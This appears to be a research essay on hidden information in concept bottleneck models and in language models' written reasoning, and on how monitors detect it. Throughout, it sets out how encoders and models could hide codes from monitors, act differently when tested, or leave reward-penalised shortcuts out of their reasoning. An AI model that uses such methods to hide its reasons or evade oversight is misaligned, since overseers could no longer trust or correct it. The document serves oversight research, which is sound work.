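A signal can carry forbidden information without producing a gap. Anwar and colleagues adapted a task from Farquhar and colleagues in which a model summarizes a loan application and then predicts the decision from the summary. In the training data, the applicant's nationality determines the decision, while the legitimate rule, whether income exceeds expenses, is right only 70% of the time. The researchers rewarded the model for giving its summaries a positive or negative tone depending on nationality and penalized it for mentioning nationality. The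 trained model predicted about 90% of the decisions correctly.

They then compared this model with the original, untrained version as the sentinel. Both predicted about 88% of decisions correctly from the summaries, because any capable reader can recognize a favorable tone. Without the summary, the sentinel had scored lower than the trained model, so the summary improved its score more, and the normalized gap was −1.00. When the task was to name the nationality, the summary helped neither model, and the gap was 0.00. By this definition, the summaries were not steganographic.

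They would still be a problem for anyone who wanted loan decisions to ignore nationality. The summary gives the monitor enough information to predict the decision, but does not reveal that nationality determined the tone. The gap measures whether a code is private, not whether the information in it is permitted. A public code may also become private later. Farquhar and colleagues found that much longer training replaced the public code with one that the untrained model read less well than the trained model did.

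### Conditions and blind spots

Anwar and colleagues list three conditions for using the method:

- The monitor can intercept the signal and replay it to different readers.
- The monitor can see how a reader responds without allowing irreversible harm.
- The hidden information affects the reader's behavior before the test ends.

Concept models usually satisfy the first two, because running a head on stored concept values takes little compute and does no harm. The third can fail if the information matters only later, for example if someone collects concept values from many photographs before acting on them.

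Even when all three conditions hold, the measure has limits, and the paper's appendix proves two of them. The proofs assume that the receiver and the sentinel read ordinary content equally well and differ only in whether they have the key. The first limit is that, for any test setting, there is a signal with no gap in that setting but a positive gap once the readers are given one more fact that was missing from the test.

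The proof uses a signal that reveals the answer only when combined with the missing fact. Let Y be a yes-or-no answer and W an independent random bit, such as a coin toss that the readers have not seen. The sender encrypts Y XOR W. The receiver can decrypt this bit, but without W it is random and reveals nothing about Y. Once W is known, the receiver can work out Y exactly, but the sentinel still cannot decrypt the bit. In practice, W could be any condition present in real use but absent from the test.

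The other result is that, for any finite list of tasks, a sender can hide a random bit unrelated to all of them. The gap is then zero on every listed task, even though the receiver can always identify the bit and the sentinel guesses it correctly only half the time. The sender gains little from such a message on the listed tasks, because the bit cannot help the receiver with any of them. Adding tasks can only reduce the set of messages that escape detection, so a monitor should begin with the uses of hidden information that would do the most harm.

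A positive gap can also be a false alarm if the sentinel is less able than the receiver. In the paper's example, the signal is the answer, 0 or 1, plus random noise, and it hides no message. A receiver who picks the nearer value is right about 69% of the time. A sentinel who can only give the same answer every time is right half the time, which leaves a gap of 19 percentage points. Trying several sentinels helps rule out this explanation, since a gap that persists with very capable sentinels is stronger evidence of a code.

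Finally, a receiver with information about the test may deliberately perform badly to close the gap. Anwar and colleagues argue that this is harder than in most tests, because the receiver has to match a sentinel, possibly without information about the sentinel's ability. The head of an ordinary concept model cannot do this by itself because it always computes the same decision from the same concept values. But a strategic encoder could stop sending the message when it detects a test.

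### Comparing two heads

For a concept layer, the model's own head is the receiver, and a fresh head trained only on true concepts can serve as the sentinel. The monitor runs the encoder on new photographs and gives both heads the same concept values. Without those values, both could only guess the most common answer, so the starting scores cancel and the gap is

Δ = A(f, ĉ) − A(f′, ĉ),

where A is accuracy, f is the original head, f′ is the fresh head and ĉ is the encoder's output. This differs from the intervention score, which gives the original head true concepts instead of predicted ones.

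In the example with species A to D, the encoder's beak values identify all four species, so the original head is always right. The fresh head has learned only that two species have hooked beaks and two have straight ones, so it is right half the time. A blind guess is right 25% of the time, so the original head gains 75 percentage points over guessing and the fresh head gains 25. The gap is 50 points, or 0.67 when normalized.

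Koh and colleagues' experiments include such a comparison. Their independent and sequential bird models share an encoder, but only the independent model's head was trained on true concepts. The two models were about equally accurate, so the sequential head had no advantage. The joint model has a different encoder, so to test it, a monitor would have to feed the joint model's concept values to a head trained on true concepts.

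A positive gap would not prove that the encoder has a code. In the earlier example, the encoder cannot detect the concept that determines the answer. The original head relies on a second concept and is right 90% of the time, while a fresh head relies on the undetected concept and is right half the time. The gap is 40 points, although the encoder hides no information. The monitor can reduce this problem by adding random errors to the fresh head's training data at the encoder's error rates. In this example, the fresh head would then learn to ignore the undetected concept, and the gap would disappear.

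Unfamiliar inputs can also mislead a fresh head. In an appendix experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained models to write and read loan summaries in six codes, and trained a sentinel only on ordinary summaries. The receivers were always right, while the sentinel's accuracy ranged from 48% to 74%, compared with 68% on ordinary summaries. For one code, the sentinel did badly mainly because the summaries were in an unfamiliar style. When it first rewrote them in its own style, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65%, and its gap with the receiver fell from 52 to 35 points. A head trained on zeros and ones may have similar trouble with probabilities or logits, so a monitor should convert the values to the form the head was trained on.

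Both heads must also have the same structure, because a flexible head may outperform a linear one even on true concepts. If the model has a bypass, the monitor has to hold its contents fixed, or the original head will have information that the fresh head never receives. If a gap remains after these precautions, the original head is probably using something in the concept values that the concepts' names do not explain. That could still be a pattern in the encoder's ordinary errors, such as those caused by poor photographs of one species.

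A zero gap is also only limited evidence that no information is hidden, because the fresh head may be able to decode it. For example, an encoder trained on the voted bird labels could output values typical of the species even for parts that are not visible in the photograph. A fresh head trained on the same labels would predict the species from these values as well as the original head does. There would be no gap, as in the loan task, even though the values would not describe what the photograph shows. Leakage scores based on per-image labels would be better suited to detecting this problem.

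Average accuracy can also hide a rare signal. A mark that appears in one photograph in a thousand can change the gap by at most 0.1 percentage points. A monitor can find such cases by comparing the two heads' decisions on each photograph, but only if the mark appears in the test set.

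## Preventing leakage and what it costs

Leaked information affects a decision only if the encoder puts it into the concept values and the head can use it. Each remedy targets one of these conditions. Most also lower the model's accuracy, because the leaked information was improving its predictions.

### Training the head separately

Independent training is the simplest remedy, since the head isn't trained on the encoder's outputs and so can't learn to use information hidden in them. On the bird task, Havasi and colleagues measured a species accuracy of 72.8% for an independently trained soft model and 82.7% for their best joint model. They also used hospital records to predict an early warning score, which alerts staff that a patient may be deteriorating, from 22 concepts such as "severe fever". The gap on that task was only about two points, 45.9% against 48.0%.

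Any extra information in the soft values remains available to another head. When Havasi and colleagues trained the head on the encoder's outputs instead, accuracy rose to 73.9% for the birds and 47.6% for the hospital scores, although part of that rise may come from the head adapting to the encoder's ordinary errors. Independent training protects a model only as long as nobody fine-tunes the head on the encoder's outputs.

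### Binarizing the concepts

If the head receives only zeros and ones, the encoder can't pass hidden information through the exact concept values. It can still pass some through its pattern of mistakes, but the error rates limit how much.

Havasi and colleagues train the heads of their hard models on true concepts. To predict, a model draws 200 sets of zeros and ones according to the encoder's probabilities, runs the head on each set and averages the answers. The average still depends on the exact probabilities. In the four-species example, a head trained on true beaks divides its answer equally between A and B for a hooked beak, and between C and D for a straight one. A beak value of 0.9 therefore gives A and B 45% each, and 0.8 gives them 40% each. Neither value favors A over B, so this head cannot use the code. A head that received all 200 draws at once could count the ones and usually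 tell 0.9 from 0.8.

Binarizing removes leaked information only from what the head receives. In one hard model, Almudévar and colleagues found that the values before rounding reduced uncertainty about an object's horizontal position, which was not on the concept list, by 28.2%, compared with 28.1% for a standard concept bottleneck. A monitor who reads such a model's probabilities may therefore see leaked information that plays no part in the decision.

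The loss of accuracy depends on how complete the concept list is. A hard model reached 79.5% with the complete list of voted bird attributes, about three points below the best joint model. The loss can be severe when the list is incomplete, as happened with the shapes of rendered objects.

### Modeling how concepts depend on each other

Part of the gap between hard and soft models comes from encoders that predict each concept separately and so cannot represent that "fur" and "scales" exclude each other. Havasi and colleagues instead predict the concepts in sequence, each from the image and all the concepts sampled before it. Once the model has sampled "fur", the probability of "scales" drops to zero.

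The chain raised the hard model's species accuracy from 79.5% to 81.7%. On the hospital data, accuracy rose from 46.6% to 48.5%, slightly above the best soft model. The share of bird photographs with all 112 concepts right rose from 68.0% to 81.4%, which almost equals the species accuracy. We would expect this if the encoder recognizes the species and then fills in its typical attributes. Because the concept labels were the voted ones, the result does not show that the encoder became better at detecting what is visible.

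With the chain, when a person corrects one concept, the model's estimates for earlier concepts can change too, because the model gives more weight to draws that had made the corrected value likely. The chained model also takes longer to train. Havasi and colleagues report a little under an hour on one graphics processor for a soft bird model and about four and a half hours for the chained one.

A chain removes one cause of leakage, because the head no longer needs the exact probabilities to infer which concepts go together. But the chain doesn't reduce the number of patterns the encoder can send.

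### Minimal concept bottlenecks

Almudévar and colleagues try to remove the extra information from the concept values themselves. A standard concept bottleneck has a concept head that predicts concept cⱼ from the value zⱼ, which trains the encoder to represent the concept in zⱼ. Their minimal concept bottleneck model adds a representation head that predicts zⱼ from cⱼ alone. If zⱼ also varies with the background, the representation head cannot predict that variation, and training penalizes the encoder for it.

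The encoder's output is random. For input x, zⱼ follows a normal distribution with mean fⱼ(x) and variance 1, written p(zⱼ|x). The representation head's prediction q(zⱼ|cⱼ) is also normal with variance 1, and its mean g(cⱼ) is 3 if a yes-or-no concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The penalty is the average relative entropy between the two, which splits into two parts:

E[D(p(zⱼ|x)‖q(zⱼ|cⱼ))] = I(Zⱼ;X|Cⱼ) + E[D(p(zⱼ|cⱼ)‖q(zⱼ|cⱼ))].

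The first part is the extra information, the quantity that minimality requires to be zero. The second part cannot be negative, so the penalty is never smaller than the extra information, and a penalty of zero means that there is none. For these normal distributions, the relative entropy for a single photograph is

½(fⱼ(x) − g(cⱼ))² nats, or about 0.72(fⱼ(x) − g(cⱼ))² bits.

In practice, the encoder has to place every hooked beak as close to 3 as possible, and every straight one as close to −3. Training minimizes

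L_Y + β Σⱼ L_C,ⱼ + γ Σⱼ E[D(p(zⱼ|x)‖q(zⱼ|cⱼ))],

where L_Y is the loss on the decision, L_C,ⱼ is the loss on concept j, β plays the role that λ played in joint training, and γ sets the weight of the penalty.

Suppose the encoder places species A at 3.5 and species B at 2.5 to tell them apart. The penalty for each is 0.18 bits. Because of the noise, a receiver can recover only about 0.16 of the 1 bit that separates the two species. Without noise, the receiver could read any difference, however small, so the bound holds only if the noise stays on when the model is in use.

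This penalty also responds to leakage that the leakage scores can miss. If the noise in each value is independent, the penalties sum to an upper bound on the extra information in all the values together. The XOR code, which CTL and ICL miss completely, would therefore raise the penalty, because it has to move values away from 3 and −3.

### Results of the minimal models

Almudévar and colleagues tested the method by leaving some facts that matter to the task out of the concept list. In Shapes3D, for example, the task is to name an object's shape, and the true concepts determine the shape only when combined with the floor and wall colors, which are not on the list. The first number in each cell below is how much of the uncertainty about the missing facts, in percent, the concept values remove for someone who already knows the true concepts. The second is task accuracy in percent.

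| Model | MPI3D (rendered objects) | Shapes3D | CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | Birds | AwA2 (animals) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 35.0 / 100.0 | 45.5 / 100.0 | 19.8 / 72.1 | 3.8 / 77.4 | 1.5 / 91.6 |
| Standard concept bottleneck | 28.1 / 99.9 | 18.1 / 100.0 | 18.5 / 73.8 | 3.8 / 77.6 | 1.4 / 91.1 |
| Minimal, low γ | 10.7 / 92.7 | 2.5 / 100.0 | 18.0 / 72.4 | 3.4 / 78.3 | 1.0 / 90.6 |
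| Minimal, medium γ | 6.7 / 46.0 | 0.2 / 32.2 | 18.1 / 70.8 | 2.8 / 77.4 | 0.9 / 90.1 |
| Minimal, high γ | 0.0 / 24.9 | 0.0 / 30.1 | 17.6 / 70.5 | 2.4 / 73.5 | 0.7 / 88.7 |

On the two rendered datasets, a strong penalty removed the measurable leakage, and accuracy fell to about what hard models achieve with the same concepts. Almudévar and colleagues consider this drop a success, since the earlier accuracy depended on information outside the named concepts. The penalty had less effect on the photographs in CIFAR-10, where most of the extra information remained, and the researchers acknowledge that complete removal is difficult when images vary a lot.

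The low-γ model on Shapes3D shows that a decision may need very little leakage. Its concept values removed only 2.5% of the uncertainty about the floor and wall colors, yet it classified every shape correctly, while models without leakage classified about 30% correctly. The encoder apparently sent the shape itself, which reveals little about the colors. A probe for the missing facts can therefore detect almost no leakage even when the head receives the complete answer.

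Information irrelevant to the task was easier to remove. The orientation of objects in Shapes3D and their vertical position in MPI3D disappeared from the concept values at every setting of γ, because keeping them brought a penalty and no benefit. Even with a high γ, average concept accuracy fell by no more than half a percentage point, for example from 96.3% to 95.8% on the bird dataset.

On CIFAR-10 and the bird dataset, corrections also improved minimal models with a low or medium γ more than any other type, while a standard concept bottleneck could make more errors after a person had corrected several concepts. On the animal dataset, where every model leaked little, all types responded to corrections about equally well. To correct a concept in a minimal model, the designer sets its value to 3 or −3, where training has already placed it, so the percentiles that Koh and colleagues used are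 unnecessary.

A designer still has to choose γ without knowing which facts are missing from the list. Almudévar and colleagues suggest using measures that need only the concepts and their values, such as the oracle impurity score. Across their models, the rank correlation between this score and the measured leakage was between 0.66 and 0.90, but Parisini and colleagues had found the score high even for hard models. It may be useful for comparing settings of one method, but a low score would not show that a model is free of leakage.

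### What a small average penalty allows

The penalty is an average over the training data, so a large message in a few photographs can add almost nothing to it. Suppose one photograph in a thousand contains a special mark, and the encoder signals this by raising the value for a hooked beak from 3 to 9. The head can detect the jump almost perfectly, while a monitor who reads the value as a yes or a no still sees a hooked beak. The penalty for each marked photograph is 26 bits, which adds only 0.026 bits to the average. An encoder that hides nothing but misses its target by about 0.2 on every photograph has a slightly higher average penalty.

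Training would tend to remove the signal if it brought no benefit, but only if the mark occurs in the training data. The bird training set has 5,994 photographs, so a mark that appears in one photograph in 100,000 has about a 6% chance of occurring there at all. If it is absent, the penalty does not restrict what the encoder does when the mark appears later.

The same problem is worse with a strategic model. On the training distribution, the penalty on any code is at least as large as the information the code carries. But a model that can distinguish training from use could keep its values at 3 and −3 during training and send messages later. For such a model, a designer needs a limit that holds for every input, such as clipping the values to a fixed range before adding the noise. With clipping at −3 and 3 and noise of variance 1, each value could still carry more than 1 bit, so this limit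 is no tighter than simple rounding.

### Adding noise

A designer can also use randomness inside the encoder. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* tests Monte Carlo dropout, which keeps switching off random parts of the encoder at prediction time and averages the results of many runs. The experiments used a nearest-neighbor classifier as the head, so that the measure of available information would not depend on how well a neural head had trained. The table gives task accuracy in percent. "Blobs" is an artificial dataset in which the concept is unrelated to the label. The digit task is the odd-or-even test with two digits as concepts and no examples of either digit. In both, a head given the true concepts would do no better than chance. "Overlapping blobs" is an artificial dataset in which the concept cannot be determined for one of the two labels.

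| What the head receives | Blobs | Odd or even digits | Overlapping blobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One soft value | 85.6 | 67.3 | 99.7 |
| Average of soft values over many runs | 83.7 | 64.9 | 99.3 |
| Average of rounded values over many runs | 49.7 | 50.2 | 95.2 |
| One rounded value | 49.5 | 50.5 | 51.9 |

Averaging soft values left nearly all the leakage in place. When the model rounded the result of each run before averaging, accuracy on the first two tasks fell to chance, and the average could still express uncertainty. The paper concludes that this method removes leaked information, but whether it does depends on how leakage is defined. In the last column, the encoder's uncertainty reveals the label and the true concept does not. The rise in accuracy there from 51.9% to 95.2% is therefore leakage if leakage means information beyond the true concepts, even though the value accurately reflects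 the encoder's uncertainty.

The method also only loosely limits how much information an encoder could learn to hide. The average of 100 yes-or-no results can take 101 values, enough for up to 6.7 bits per concept, and an encoder could learn to control how often its runs agree. Adding noise outside the encoder sets a firmer limit but also makes the legitimate values less precise.

### Having a trusted system recompute the concepts

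In Lampson's masking, the customer works out the bill from a published price list. The closest equivalent for a concept bottleneck is to discard the encoder's concept values and have a separate trusted system compute them from the input. The original encoder then has no influence on the head, so it cannot leak information through any encoding strategy.

Systems that could do this already produce concept labels. For CIFAR-10, Almudévar and colleagues used 143 attributes written by GPT-3 and obtained the yes-or-no values by using CLIP, a vision-language model, to compare each image with a description of the attribute and with its negation. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that such pipelines require concepts that people can put into words and a general model that covers the domain, which specialized tasks may not have.

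The trusted system also makes mistakes, and these may depend on the image in ways that a head could learn to exploit. Training the head on true concepts reduces this risk. The larger problem is that a trusted system good enough to replace the encoder makes the encoder unnecessary. A designer could use a weaker trusted system only to overrule values that are clearly wrong. But if that system is uncertain about 12 of the 112 bird attributes, the encoder can still produce any of 2¹² patterns, and those 12 bits are more than enough to identify the species. A trained paraphraser plays a similar role in written reasoning and must also be trusted.

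### The case for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that eliminating leakage is the wrong goal. The main evidence is the bird model with 22 named concepts and 500 extra values, which identified species with 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model without the extra values. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well, with average AUCs of 93.7% and 93.9%. Since real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that a model without leakage will often be too inaccurate to use.

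The paper calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The representation of each concept i consists of a part C̄ᵢ, which an intervention changes, and a remainder Rᵢ, which it leaves unchanged. R denotes all the remainders together, which in the bird model are the 500 extra values.

- Sufficiency: I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C). The remainder holds everything the input reveals about the answer that the concepts do not.
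- Localization: I(Y;C̄ᵢ|R,Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y;Cᵢ|C₋ᵢ), where the subscript −i means all concepts except i. What concept i contributes to the answer is in the part that an intervention changes, and the model has not copied it elsewhere.

Training can encourage sufficiency by adding a term L_int, the model's task loss when every concept is set to its true value. The lowest possible value of this loss is H(Y|C,R) = H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C). The data fixes H(Y|C), so training can lower this minimum only by putting more information about Y into R. There is no equally direct way to train for localization. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that it follows from neural networks' tendency to learn simple solutions, because using a correct concept value that is already available is simpler than encoding the same information again elsewhere.

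The experiments support the claim that leaky models can respond well to corrections. With 22 concepts, several types of leaky model trained without L_int gained almost nothing from corrections, including joint models that pass on logits and models with 500 extra values. With L_int, all of them improved as a person corrected more concepts. The close match between the heads' five most important inputs also depended on L_int. Without it, only about two of the five matched those of an independent model. Similar improvements appeared on four other tasks. One exception was a model that stored its extra information in the concept values themselves. On an animal task with only 9 of 85 attributes, it was initially more accurate than an independent model, but lost accuracy when the first corrections overwrote that information.

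Even these conditions do not make every correction safe. Verghese and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, prove this with a small example. C and U are independent fair coin tosses, C is a named concept, U is a fact missing from the concept list, and the answer is Y = C + 10U. The encoder's estimate of C, Ĉ, is wrong 1% of the time, and its extra value is Z = Ĉ XOR U. The head recovers U by computing Ĉ XOR Z, so it gets U right even when Ĉ is wrong, and the answer is then off by only 1. If a person corrects Ĉ but leaves Z alone, the head gets U wrong and the answer is off by 10. Correcting these errors raises the average squared error from 0.01 to 1, although localization holds exactly and sufficiency falls short by only 0.08 bits. Espinosa Zarlenga had already cautioned that the conditions describe the representation, and that good behavior under intervention also depends on the head.

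On the bird data, Verghese and colleagues trained models on 80 different sets of 50 concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With L_int, correcting all 50 lowered the loss on average, but in 91.2% of the orders the loss at some point rose above its value before any correction. They then added a second term to the training loss that penalizes the model whenever correcting one more concept makes its prediction worse. This reduced the share of such orders to 51.4% with almost no change in accuracy, and the average worst increase in loss fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Because the increases were usually small, the share of harmful orders overstates the problem.

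### The reply from oversight

Sufficiency makes the model harder to monitor. It requires a channel that carries everything about the answer that the named concepts leave out, but it doesn't limit what else the channel can carry, and the contents are unlabeled. In the bird model, the channel consists of 500 numbers. At 32 bits each, they could hold 16,000 bits per photograph, while identifying the species takes only 7.64.

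Sufficiency can require information that the model should not use. In the loan data from the steganography experiments, the decisions followed the applicant's nationality. If the only named concept is the legitimate one of whether income exceeds expenses, a sufficient remainder has to carry the effect of nationality. The model would then be highly accurate, and if localization also held, it could respond sensibly to corrections of the legitimate concept while still discriminating by nationality.

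Inspecting the remainder may not reveal this. In an example from Verghese and colleagues, the extra value Z is statistically independent of the missing fact U, so a monitor who examines Z alone learns nothing about U. The head still recovers U by combining Z with the concept value. A remainder could also hold a rare signal, which would barely change average accuracy or average responses to corrections.

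Espinosa Zarlenga partly answers this objection by noting that with an incomplete concept list, even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. This is true if explaining a prediction means accounting for the right answer. A monitor usually wants to know why the model gave the answer it did, and in a model without leakage or a bypass, the named concepts explain that answer even when it is wrong. The 47.6% model makes many more mistakes, but a monitor can trace each one to the values of the listed concepts.

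The paper leaves the question of safety open. It calls worries about shortcuts, fairness and privacy legitimate, but sets them aside because they affect neural networks in general. *Position*, a set of conference slides on the same argument (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026), likewise lists three objections to leakage and expresses doubt only about those that concern interventions and interpretability. The disagreement is therefore narrower than the paper's title suggests. Benign leakage may be a good trade-off for a user who wants accurate predictions, a partial explanation and a way to correct mistakes, but it is a poor one for a monitor who has to rule out hidden reasons.

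### Extra channels with a switch

Some designs keep the extra channel but let people turn it off. Havasi and colleagues add up to 100 hard, unlabeled values to their bird model and train a small second network to predict these values from the named concepts alone. Replacing the real values with the predicted ones turns the channel off, because the decision then depends on the photograph only through the named concepts. With incomplete concept lists, the model was as accurate as a leaky joint model when the channel was on, and as accurate as a hard model built without the channel when it was off. A monitor can run the model both ways on every photograph and look more closely at those where the decision changes.

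Debot and Marra penalize the difference between the same two predictions during training, which makes the model rely less on its bypass. They also show how to use a test set to estimate how often the predictions will agree on new data. For 60% agreement on 1,000 test examples, they report a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62%, but their formula gives about 56% to 64%. By the same formula, a model whose predictions agree on all 1,000 examples could still use the bypass in about 4% of cases.

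### The pump

A similar argument arose in computer security in the 1990s. Moskowitz and Kang held that designers can never fully eliminate covert channels from many practical high-security systems, because the systems need some of the same signals to work reliably.

They illustrate this with a payroll database in which the hours worked are Low data and the pay records are High, or secret. A Low program asks the pay system to calculate the week's pay, waits for confirmation, and then resets the hours to zero. A malicious High program can send secrets to Low by varying how long the confirmation takes. Other researchers had proposed blocking the confirmation, giving Low an immediate empty reply, and keeping old copies of the hours for the pay system to read later. This closes the channel, but Low can no longer find out whether the request arrived. Storage is also limited, so the database may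 delete the old hours before the pay system has read them.

Their compromise is the pump, a buffer that stores each message from Low, confirms receipt, and passes the message on to High. It deletes its copy only after High has confirmed delivery. The pump delays its confirmations to Low by a random time based on a moving average of High's recent response times. Low therefore slows down when High is busy, as a reliable system requires, but it cannot observe the timing of any single response. High can still influence the average, so a little information leaks, and Moskowitz and Kang call the pump "quasi-secure". They report that it makes even a short message very difficult to leak quickly, and that it does not reduce performance when the two sides work at about the same speed.

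The pump can add noise to the leak without damaging its useful data, because the two travel in opposite directions. The data goes from Low to High, and the leak goes back in the timing of the confirmations. In a concept model, the useful and the hidden information travel in the same direction and often in the same numbers, so noise damages both.

The practice of giving a necessary signal only the capacity it needs does carry over. A designer who accepts that the concept list is incomplete could replace 500 free values with a few binary ones, record them for every decision, and test how accuracy changes with their number. Three binary values could carry at most 3 bits per photograph, whatever the encoder does. Whether that is safe depends on what the bits convey, since a single bit is enough to pass on the effect of nationality on a loan decision.

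## Written reasoning as a bottleneck

Three binary values can carry at most 3 bits. Many language models instead write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, and this text, known as a chain of thought, can run to thousands of words. A monitor can read it for the model's reasons, much as a clinician reads a list of concepts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organizations, recommends investing in such monitoring but warns that it misses some misbehavior and may be fragile.

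### How text differs from a list of concepts

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It picks each token from a fixed vocabulary by running once through all its layers, a computation called a forward pass. That token then becomes part of the input to the next pass. The same network is both sender and receiver, so using a code in the text would not require coordinating two separate networks.

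An encoder's error rate limits the extra information in hard concepts. A monitor can count the errors because each concept has a true value, such as whether a photograph shows a hooked beak. Written reasoning has no error rate to put into this bound, because a sentence such as "Let me check the second case" has no agreed true value, and many different texts would be acceptable accounts of the same reasoning.

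The alphabet is also far larger. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token could carry up to log₂ 100,000 = 16.6 bits, and 1,000 tokens could carry 16,600. A hidden code could use only part of this, because the text still has to make sense. What matters is the choice that remains once the meaning is fixed, such as whether to write "so" or "therefore". If Z is the text, X the input and M the meaning that a reader takes from the text, then

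I(Z;X|M) ≤ H(Z|M).

Suppose the model can choose between two equally acceptable options at each token, which gives it one free bit per token. A text of 1,000 tokens could then hide 1,000 bits, about 130 times the number needed to name one of 200 bird species. The assumption is crude, since many tokens allow no choice and others allow dozens of options. But even if only one token in 20 offered a two-way choice, the text could hide 50 bits.

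The model may use none of this capacity. Language models usually pick tokens partly at random, and a random choice between "so" and "therefore" carries no information about the input. Such choices add to H(Z|M) but not to I(Z;X|M). I(Z;X|M) is harder to estimate for written reasoning than for concept values because it depends on M, and two careful readers can take different meanings from the same paragraph.

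### Two ways for text to fail

The model may compute its answer without using its written reasoning, which is a bypass. The usual design allows this because the question is still in the input when the model writes its answer. A channel-control policy would forbid that path. The reasoning may also carry information that the model can use but its reader doesn't see, which makes it a covert channel. For example, the model could encode a bit by writing a bulleted list for 0 or a numbered list for 1, then use that bit later in its reasoning.

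Two experiments help distinguish these failures. One removes the written reasoning, and the other rewords it without changing its meaning.

| How the model uses the text | Accuracy without the text | Accuracy with a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| It computes the answer elsewhere (bypass) | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| It relies on a code in the wording | Lower | Lower |
| It relies on the ordinary meaning | Lower | Unchanged |

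A model can mix these uses, for instance by working out most of an answer internally and checking it in writing. The results would then fall between those in the table's rows.

The architecture limits what a bypass can do. Within a forward pass, information moves up through a fixed number of layers. Later passes can read internal values from earlier ones, but this information also moves only upward. A result from the top layer can return to the bottom layer only as a written token. A long calculation in which each step depends on the previous one must therefore pass through the text at some point.

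Anthropic's February 2026 sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 makes a limited claim based on this. Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model describes its reasoning completely and accurately, but it expects that a model is not doing sophisticated step-by-step reasoning about a topic that does not appear legibly in the text. This argument needs separate evidence that the text contains no hidden code. It also gives little protection against harmful decisions that take few reasoning steps. Anthropic's later report on Claude Mythos Preview acknowledges that a model might not need much step-by-step reasoning to deliberately underperform in subtle ways.

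### Reasoning that stays out of the text

The simplest evidence for a bypass comes from replacing a model's reasoning with filler, such as a repeated "1 2 3". The filler carries no information about the problem, so any benefit must come from the extra forward passes. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 benefits from filler to a limited extent, and describes the hidden work as almost strictly parallel, because the passes can compute several things at once but cannot build a long chain of results.

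In April 2026, written reasoning still made a large difference on hard problems. Anthropic found that the mathematical tasks Mythos Preview could complete half the time were much longer when it could write out its reasoning. By December, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. It also found that other oversight methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

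Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (November 2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models' ability to reason without writing out the steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. If that pattern continues, models will be able to do more of their reasoning outside the written text as base models improve, even if developers never penalize anything a model writes. A problem that needs written steps today may not need them in the next model, so anyone monitoring these models would have to repeat the test without text on each new one.

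*Monitoring Monitorability*, an earlier study by Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, found that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor, and that reading them works better than watching a model's actions alone. But a model that needs fewer written steps leaves less for a monitor to read. OpenAI's system card for its Astra model, quoted in the blog post *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehavior than earlier models' reasoning did. The decrease alone does not show whether the information has left the text or taken a form the monitor does not recognize.

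### A penalty on written reasoning

Google reported a clearer case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The first figure alone might have looked like better behavior. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

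Both figures measure what the text mentions, so they show that the model omitted the shortcut from its text. To show that it used a hidden code, a researcher would need evidence that the wording still carried information about the shortcut and that the model used that information. One test would be to change the wording and check whether the model still took the shortcut. The figures don't rule out a code, but they can be explained without one. The model still had the task as input, a simple shortcut may need no written planning, and leaving the shortcut out of the text was enough to avoid the penalty.

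In the loan experiment of Anwar and colleagues, by contrast, information about nationality moved into the tone of the summary. That model had to predict the decision from the summary alone, so leaving out nationality completely would have made its predictions less accurate. These two cases suggest that a penalty on text tends to make a model omit the penalized information if it can bypass the text, and encode it in the text if it can't. Closing the bypass may therefore make hidden codes more likely.

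Keeping all such pressure out of training is difficult. Anthropic reports that a technical error exposed Mythos Preview's reasoning to the code that computes rewards in 8% of episodes of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. Anthropic does not know whether this significantly affected the model's reasoning. The model was also influenced indirectly, because its early training used transcripts from previous models, which had learned from still older ones. Some of those older models had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

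### Testing for a code by paraphrase

The main published test for a code in a leading model's reasoning comes from Roger (2025), in *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do*. It has four steps:

1. Collect 10,000 correct solutions to mathematics problems, with their written reasoning, from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
2. Have another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, paraphrase the reasoning under rules that standardize its style.
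3. Train one copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model on the original reasoning and another on the paraphrases. The base model is the model as it was before it learned to reason in this way.
4. Give both copies new problems, let them write their own reasoning, and compare their accuracy.

If the original wording contained a useful code that the paraphrases destroyed, the second copy should do worse. Roger found that the two copies were almost equally accurate. Two further copies, one trained to answer with no reasoning and one trained to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering, both did poorly. For these problems, the results therefore fit the last row of the table, in which the model relies on the ordinary meaning of the text.

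In a discussion below the post, Roger estimated how much a code could still contribute to accuracy. The accuracy gap between the two copies was about 1.4 percentage points. If paraphrasing had broken only a fifth of the links between wording and later reasoning, a code's full contribution might be five times the gap, or about 7 points, while written reasoning as a whole raised accuracy by more than 50. Roger added that a gap of about 5 points in a future model would be very concerning. By the same calculation, a code could account for 25 points with a gap of that size.

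Anthropic has repeated the test on later models. It reports that paraphrasing Opus 4.6's reasoning did not reduce the model's ability to solve mathematics problems. For Mythos Preview, it used 9,000 mathematics transcripts and a newer paraphraser, Claude Sonnet 4, and again found very similar accuracy after paraphrasing. It concluded that people can probably understand most of the information the model uses in its mathematical reasoning.

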